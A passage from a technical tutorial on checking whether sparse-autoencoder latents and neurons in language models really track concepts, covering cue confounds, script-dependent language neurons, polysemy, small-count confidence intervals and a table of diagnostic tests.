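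Whether a general latent exists at all can depend on the training penalty. Suppose that k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once, and that each active latent costs a penalty λ. A separate latent for each concept costs kλ. One shared latent for fruit costs only λ, but it adds an error of about kα², where α is how much each concept differs from the shared part. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, show that the shared latent is cheaper when

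λ > α²k/(k − 1)

In their simulations, the switch came within 15 per cent of this value in all 30 settings. Whether a network appears to have a fruit component can therefore depend on how the SAE was trained.

### Following the word or the script

A component can also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. A's counts, for example, are compatible with a component that responds to the word "acid" and ignores chemistry otherwise:

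| Texts | Number | A fires on |
|---|---|---|
| chemistry, with "acid" | 165 | 160 |
| chemistry, without "acid" | 35 | 0 |
| other, with "acid" | 42 | 40 |
| other, without "acid" | 9,758 | 0 |

A's RSJ weight is still 6.86 over all the texts, but only 0.59 among texts that contain "acid", because A fires on nearly all of those whatever their subject. A's firing is evidence of chemistry in this collection, as the theory implies, but that evidence depends on how often "acid" and chemistry occur together, which can differ in other texts.

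*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* offers a real example by testing whether the language neurons and latents that LAPE selects follow a language or its writing system. The researchers converted sentences in Hindi and other languages into Latin letters and ran the selection again. If the components followed the language, the two selections should have been nearly the same, but their overlap was typically below 0.3, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical sets). The romanised text also shared almost no components with English, so the model wasn't simply treating it as English.

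Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. The components therefore seem to depend more on characters and words than on grammar. The pattern persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand that text doesn't fully explain the pattern.

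A component whose activity depends on the script can still have a large effect on the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers set the neurons that LAPE selected only when Hindi was written in its own script to their average values on English text. The model switched to fluent English and its perplexity fell to 0.31 times the normal value, so perplexity alone would make the edit look like an improvement. The same kind of edit in Llama-3-8B raised perplexity almost eightfold. In the smaller model, editing the neurons that LAPE selected in both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5 per cent.

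The study concludes that neurons which survive changes of script or word order matter most for generating text. Its results support this for word order but not for script. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that survived word shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for those that didn't. For script, the neurons that did not survive had the larger effects.

A neuron that recognises a single word can also look polysemantic if the word has several senses. One that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and about loans may be responding only to the word, in which case the right description is "the word bank", not "rivers and loans". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined GPT-2 neurons that respond to particular words and found that 67.3 per cent did not distinguish between a word's senses, and only 0.1 per cent clearly did.

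*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a latent chosen by comparing reasoning with ordinary text may respond only to a telltale word such as "wait". It adds that some latents may respond to both, so a response to the word doesn't rule out a response to reasoning.

The remedy is to vary the concept and the cue separately. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) measures how often a latent still fires when the reasoning remains but the cue words are gone, and how often it stays silent when only the cue words remain. A would score 0 per cent on the first test and 5 per cent on the second. Among passages where a model backtracks without using the cue words, an SAE trained on chunks of text detected 66 per cent, compared with under 5 per cent for two SAEs trained on single tokens. These tests can only rule out cues the researcher has thought of, and texts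 rewritten to avoid the usual words may be unnatural in other ways.

### Weights from a handful of firings

C's high weight has a simpler cause, which is that three firings can't provide the accurate firing rates that the theory assumes. Confidence intervals show how much the weights could vary even with the 0.5 correction:

| Component | RSJ weight | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.86 | 6.40 to 7.32 |
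| E | 5.21 | 4.74 to 5.67 |
| B | 4.32 | 3.70 to 4.95 |
| C | 5.85 | 2.88 to 8.82 |
| D | 1.94 | −1.02 to 4.91 |
| a latent that never fires | 3.89 | −0.03 to 7.81 |

Ranking by the lower end of the interval puts C behind A, E and B, and gives the latent that never fires a score close to zero. These intervals are rough for such small counts, and they apply to one component at a time. To cover 32,768 latents at once, each interval has to extend about 4.8 standard errors in both directions instead of 1.96, and C's interval then includes zero.

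A minimum count is simpler. In their SAE experiment, Haider and colleagues considered only latents that fired on at least 10 per cent of a concept's training texts. Here that would mean 20 chemistry texts, which excludes C and D. It would also exclude a latent that fires on 15 texts about titration and nothing else, even though the lower end of that latent's interval is 4.58, above B's. A minimum count therefore removes narrow latents, including those that each cover part of a split concept, along with latents that scored well by chance.

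More texts can resolve this, and they needn't be random. If C's three texts are all about titration, the researcher can collect 50 new texts on titration and 50 on other areas of chemistry. If C fires on 45 of the first group and none of the second, it is a good titration component with the wrong label. If it fires on none of the 100, the shared topic of the original three texts was probably a coincidence.

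### From symptom to next test

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table lists the likeliest cause along with a test that could confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The weight drops when a new topic joins the contrast set | polysemantic component | read a sample of its firings on general text, at all strengths |
| Strong firings are less often on the concept than weak ones | concepts in different activation ranges | compute a separate weight for each range |
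| Ablation harms unrelated answers as much as chemistry answers | shared component, or an edit that is too crude | record each topic separately and repeat with average values instead of zero |
| The score is near zero but ablation harms chemistry answers | shared component | check whether other tasks fail too |
| The missed chemistry texts share a narrow subject | absorption | find and ablate the latents that fire on those texts |
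| Several narrow latents have high weights but each misses most chemistry texts | splitting | add them to a probe one at a time and look for jumps in F1 |
| The score collapses with new wording, another script or another source | component that follows a cue | test the concept without the cue and the cue without the concept |
| The weight is high but the component has fired only a few times | chance, or a narrower concept | collect new texts like the ones it fired on |
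| The score holds up on new texts but ablation has no effect | backup component, or information the model doesn't use | ablate it together with other high-scoring components |
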